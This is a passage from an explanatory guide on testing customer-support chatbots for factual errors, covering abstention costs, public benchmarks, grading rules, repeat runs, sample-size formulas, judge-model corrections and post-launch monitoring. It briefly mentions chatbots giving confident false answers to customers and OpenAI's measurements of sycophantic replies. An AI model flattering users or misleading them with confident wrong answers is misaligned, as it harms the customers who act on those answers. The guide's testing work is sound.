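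People respond to how confident an answer sounds. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. They also got more of the questions right, probably because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

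In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

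Both experiments support part of the objection, because people trusted a chatbot somewhat less when it admitted doubt. A vendor that measured only how much people liked its answers would have a reason to make them sound sure. But some of the lost trust was undeserved, and losing it made people more accurate. The objection also predicts that people would stop using the system, which neither experiment measured. Both dealt mainly with hedged answers, not refusals.

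The example gives a way to judge how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose each abstention costs the airline x dollars in lost business, on top of the $4 handover. With a $50 error, the two models cost the same when

632 + 8x = 258 + 27x

This gives x = $19.70. If one in ten customers left after being passed to staff, each lost customer would have to be worth almost $200 in future profit for model A to be the better choice. That is possible for an airline's frequent flyers but seems unlikely for most people who ask about baggage. But if an error costs $10, x is only 74 cents, so even slight annoyance at being passed to staff could justify choosing model A, which guesses more.

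The comparison is also a little unfair to model B, because wrong answers drive customers away too, but later. A passenger who gets a confident false answer may rate the chat highly, then leave the airline a month later when the refund doesn't arrive. Satisfaction scores collected at the end of a chat won't reflect this. Moffatt was presumably happy with the chatbot's reply at the time, since it led him to buy two tickets.

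The objection is stronger for companies that sell general-purpose chatbots. Their users can try a rival's app in seconds, and the vendor rarely bears the loss from a wrong answer. This gives vendors a reason to prefer confident models even where an airline would want cautious ones.

A deployer can also make abstentions less annoying. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" leaves the customer to find a phone number and start again. A better chatbot would give whatever answer the documents support, identify which part is uncertain, and pass the whole conversation to a member of staff. If nobody is on duty at night, it could offer a call back in the morning, but for a passenger whose flight leaves at six, the true cost of that handover is well above $4.

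## Testing candidate models on the business's own questions

The choice between models A and B depended on how often each one got the airline's own questions wrong, which no public benchmark measures. Benchmarks can help the airline decide which models to try, but to learn their error rates, it has to give each model its customers' questions and grade the replies.

### Whether public scores carry over

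A public benchmark score is a good guide to a chatbot's performance only if the questions, the documents given to the model, the settings and the language are similar to those in the chatbot's work. AA-Omniscience differs from an airline's support chat in at least the first three.

Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each model every question five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that, excluding one model that had already been retired, the models passed 43% of the time on average. The pass rate fell from 54% on the easiest questions to 12% on the hardest. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time.

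Claude Haiku 4.5 failed Saturn's test 82% of the time, the worst result of any free model. Ten months earlier, it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested at the launch of AA-Omniscience, so a bank that chose it for that reason would have had a model poorly suited to the questions in Saturn's test.

This doesn't mean that Haiku invented the most, because Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A short or cautious answer failed along with a false one. More than half of all failures were for missing information. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or about 5% of all responses together. Randall does not break down the remaining failures, so the share of responses that failed mainly because they were false could be from about 5% to 25%. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing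 that general chatbots are bad at finance. Its 57% figure is a reasonable warning about incomplete answers but does not measure how often chatbots hallucinate.

Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven AI products on voting questions, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. A Claude model leads AA-Omniscience, but in these tests one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. The announcement names products but not model versions, so the two results may concern different models. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate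 Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The same study also found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test by 22 public broadcasters working in 14 languages, found that four AI assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language. An airline with Spanish-speaking customers therefore needs to test in Spanish and count the Spanish abstentions separately.

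For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They graded a set of the repeated answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

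Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An airline could see the same kind of error if its rules differ by route or fare. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, which is a good way to find out whether answers change over time. But 22 questions, each worth 4.5% of the test, are too few to give a precise error rate for British civic questions in general.

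Some public tests resemble a particular job more closely than others. Artificial Analysis runs τ³-Banking, in which a customer-support agent has to navigate a large collection of documents and complete banking tasks. It also runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. A bank or a law firm should give these tests more weight than a test of memory, and an airline should probably do the same with τ³-Banking.

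Public scores are most useful for drawing up a shortlist of perhaps three to five models. At least one should be small and cheap. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models on questions about government services. In many cases the smaller ones did about as well as large commercial models, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

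### Choosing the questions

The best source of questions is a random sample of what customers have asked, in their own words. An airline without a chatbot can use emails, call transcripts and searches on its website, after removing personal details. Staff who write questions from memory tend to use the airline's terms, such as "compassionate travel", which makes retrieval look better than it is.

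The sample should cover many different rules. If 60 of 300 questions ask about the cabin bag limit, one wrong page could make the chatbot fail all 60. The test would then contain far fewer than 300 independent questions, and the error rate would be less certain than it appears.

Two kinds of question deserve a separate set, because a random sample may contain too few of them:

- Questions the documents don't answer, such as the one about the parrot. Each should have a close partner that the documents do answer, perhaps about a dog, so that a model can't do well by declining everything.
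- Questions with a false premise, such as "Since children fly free, do I still need to book a seat for my son?"

False premises should include recent rumours as well as old misunderstandings. In a trial that Full Fact (2026) published in August, several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, sometimes even after the charity had written about them. In the October benchmark, none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. The difference may simply reflect the choice of claims, and a tester who used only well-known myths could easily miss the problem.

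The airline should report these sets separately. Suppose a model gets 9 of 300 ordinary questions wrong and 40 of 200 difficult ones. The combined error rate is 9.8%, which overstates the 3% that most customers would experience and understates the 20% on the difficult questions the airline added. If the airline includes extra questions about refunds because mistakes there are expensive, it should report those separately too.

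Someone who knows the current rules should write the answer key, with a source and a date for each answer. The team should also save some questions for a final test. If the team rewrites the chatbot's instructions until the chatbot passes a set of questions, that set no longer shows how well the chatbot handles new ones.

### Fixing the configuration

A test result depends on the exact model version, reasoning effort, search setting, instructions, documents and any checks on the answer. The airline should record all of these and run the test through the same software that customers will use.

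ODI researchers found that models wrote less and became less accurate when given example answers to follow, a common way of trying to improve a prompt. If the team adds examples after the test, it needs to run the test again.

### Writing the grading rule first

The team should decide what counts as wrong before it sees any replies, or it may forgive mistakes by the model it already prefers. The Saturn study shows how much this decision affects the results, since its all-or-nothing rule counted many incomplete answers as failures.

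An airline could grade replies mainly as correct, wrong or abstentions. A reply is correct if it gives the current rule and any exception that applies to the customer. It is wrong if it contains a false statement that could affect the customer's decision, or omits an exception that would change what they do. It is an abstention if it gives no specific answer and offers to pass the question on. The grading scheme also has to cover hedged replies. One option is to grade "I think it's 12 kg" the same way as "It's 12 kg", because many customers will act on it.

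Each wrong answer then needs a severity grade. In the voting study, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate, but only 5.9% were inaccurate in ways that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The airline might use "minor" for an error that does no harm, "costly" for one that loses a customer money, and "serious" for one that could endanger someone or stop them travelling.

Two people should grade some of the same replies without knowing which model produced them. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague, and the airline should clarify it before comparing any models.

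### Running each question several times

A chatbot can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But on average they got every variant right on every run for only 85.8% of the families. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

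The best model slipped at least once on one family in 13. Rojas describes this as tripping up on about one easy question in 13, which greatly overstates the problem for someone who asks a question once. The benchmark probably also overstates the problem for an airline, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images. Still, their main point, that a single run can hide an unreliable answer, holds for any chatbot. GPT-6.2 Astra leads here despite its 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so a model can be consistent on easy questions and still guess at hard ones.

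Suppose a chatbot gets a refund question wrong 20% of the time. Asking it once has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and asking it five times has a 67% chance. The error rate across all questions and repeats estimates how often customers will get a wrong answer, while the share of questions with at least one wrong answer shows how many rules the chatbot handles unreliably.

Extra runs are not a substitute for extra questions, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If n is the number of questions, m the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same question, then the results are worth about as much as

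n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate questions. With 300 questions, five runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 500 and not 1,500. When the budget is tight, a good compromise is to run every question once or twice and the ones about expensive subjects five times or more.

### How many questions

Small tests can be misleading when errors are rare. If a chatbot answers 300 independent questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time. In general, zero errors in n questions rules out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the airline would need the chatbot to answer 3,000 questions without a mistake.

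Comparing two models can take even more. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of questions per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") and a 5% chance of reporting one when the models are equally good (its "significance level"). Here are some examples:

| True error rates | Questions per model |
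|---|---|
| 12% and 3% | About 130 |
| 10% and 3% | About 190 |
| 5% and 3% | About 1,500 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

The first row matches models A and B, so a few days' work would be enough to tell them apart. Telling a 3% error rate from a 5% one takes much more work. If a person takes two minutes to grade a reply, grading 1,500 replies takes 50 hours per model.

The formula assumes that each model answers different questions. If both answer the same ones, the comparison depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and the airline may need fewer questions. Suppose both models are wrong on 2% of questions, only the first is wrong on another 3%, and only the second is wrong on another 1%. Their error rates are again 5% and 3%, but about 800 questions are now enough. If the models' errors hardly overlap, using the same questions barely reduces the number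 needed.

A difference in errors that is too small to detect with several hundred questions may not matter much. An airline that finds no clear difference between two models can choose by cost, speed or how often each declines to answer, except on subjects where each mistake is very expensive.

### When a model does the grading

A judge model can grade thousands of replies in an hour, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose it flags 8% of a chatbot's answers as wrong. Checks by people show that it catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. The true error rate is then

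(flagged − false alarms) / (caught − false alarms) = (8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 3.5%

Of 1,000 answers, about 35 are wrong, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 correct answers, which makes 80 flags in all.

False alarms also make models look more alike than they are. If the same judge flags 6% of a second model's answers, that model's corrected error rate is 1.2%. The first model makes three times as many errors, although the judge flagged only a third more of its answers. The ranking is still right if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Equal accuracy is less likely if one model writes longer answers or comes from the same company as the judge.

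The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates used to make it. If people check 200 good answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10, its false-alarm rate is probably between 2% and 8%. At 2%, the chatbot's true error rate would be 6.8%, and at 8% it would be zero. If they check 2,000 good answers and find the same 5% wrongly flagged, the likely range for the true error rate narrows to about 2.4% to 4.6%.

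A more efficient method is to have people check every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. In this example, they would find 32 real errors among the 80 flagged answers. If they then checked 300 of the other 920 and found no errors, up to about 1% of those 920, or about 9 answers, could still be wrong. The chatbot's error rate in this test would be between 3.2% and about 4.1%, after 380 human checks.

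OpenAI reported that its judge agreed with people on 75% of claims, but that figure can't be used in this formula because an agreement rate doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. If 5% of claims are false, a judge that approved every claim would agree with perfect human checkers 95% of the time without catching any of the false ones.

The checked claims also can't have been typical of gpt-5-thinking. The judge found errors in 4.5% of that model's claims. If the people found no more than that, as OpenAI's review of the disagreements suggests, they and the judge could have disagreed on at most 9% of claims, but they disagreed on 25%. OpenAI's sample must have included many more doubtful claims, perhaps from older models. Readers therefore can't use the 75% agreement rate to correct OpenAI's published error rates.

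### Setting acceptance limits in advance

The cost calculation gives the airline a highest acceptable error rate for each subject. Before testing, the airline should write down these limits and the highest share of questions it can pass to staff. If the limit is 3%, a chatbot that gets 3% of the test questions wrong should not pass, because its true error rate could easily be higher. The table shows the largest number of wrong answers that would still give 95% confidence in a true rate below 3%.

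| Questions | Most wrong answers allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 300 | 3 | 65% |
| 500 | 8 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Over 99% |

A small test can protect customers from unreliable models but still reject good ones. With 100 questions, the airline would reject a model with an error rate one-third of its limit nearly two-thirds of the time. Five hundred questions seems a sensible minimum for the airline.

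Testing many models also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If five models each have a true error rate of exactly 3% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 500-question test is about one in six. The team should therefore test the winner on the questions they set aside.

Official guidance supports this general approach but leaves the numbers to the business. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to measure a system's performance in conditions similar to its actual use, document how far the results generalise, and monitor the system once it is running. The framework deliberately sets no level of acceptable risk. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI, which calls hallucination "confabulation", warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. Neither document gives a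 maximum error rate or a minimum number of test questions. A vendor could follow both and still test its chatbot on only 50 questions, so its claim to follow them is weak evidence of reliability.

### A limited launch

Real customers will ask things that nobody put in the test. The safest first step is to have the chatbot draft replies that only staff can see, while they answer customers as usual. The airline can then compare the drafts with the staff's replies, and also learn how often its staff are wrong. Next, it might offer the chatbot to 5% of visitors to its website, starting with baggage questions.

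OpenAI's work on sycophancy offers an encouraging example of a test that predicted results in use. On a fixed set of conversations, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. When OpenAI tried the new model on some real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. It probably helped that OpenAI had built the fixed set to resemble its real traffic. These figures are early, and they measure sycophancy rather than factual errors.

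The airline should decide beforehand which errors would stop the launch. A single serious error might be enough, while minor ones would count towards a weekly limit. A first week without serious errors is weak evidence of reliability, because even if the first 300 conversations contain none, up to 1% of conversations could still contain one.

### Sampling live conversations

After launch, the airline should grade a random sample of conversations every week. It can't rely on complaints instead, because customers often don't know an answer was wrong. Conversations that a claim checker flags are worth reading too, but the airline should count them separately, since they contain more errors than usual.

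If the normal error rate is 3% and the airline grades 200 replies a week, it should expect about six wrong answers a week. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about twice a year. If the true rate doubles to 6%, it has about a two in three chance of noticing in the first week and an 88% chance within two. With a sample of this size, a rise from 3% to 4% could go unnoticed for months.

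The random sample will rarely catch one outdated rule among hundreds. A nightly automated test with a fixed set of questions about the most important fees and deadlines, much like Full Fact's daily test, is a better way to find it. The answer key must change whenever the policy does, or the test will mark the new fee as an error and the old one as correct.

### When the vendor changes the model

The chatbot can also change without any action by the airline, as the Gemini app did when Google replaced Argon with Neon. When an API offers a dated or numbered version that stays fixed, the airline should use it instead of a name that always points to the newest release. Vendors eventually retire fixed versions, so this only postpones the change, but it gives the airline time to test the new version.

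The retest should use the same questions, settings and grading rule for both versions. Suppose the old version got 15 of 500 questions wrong and the new one gets 25 wrong. If the results came from two separate sets of questions, chance would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. But because both versions answered the same questions, the airline can look at the ones where the result changed. If 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. Staff can also use those 14 questions to see what to fix.

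A newer version may need different instructions, so a poor first result doesn't always mean the airline should reject it. The airline can adjust the prompt using half of the questions and test it on the other half. It should keep the old version running until the new one meets the same limits, and start testing early enough to finish before the vendor switches the old version off.
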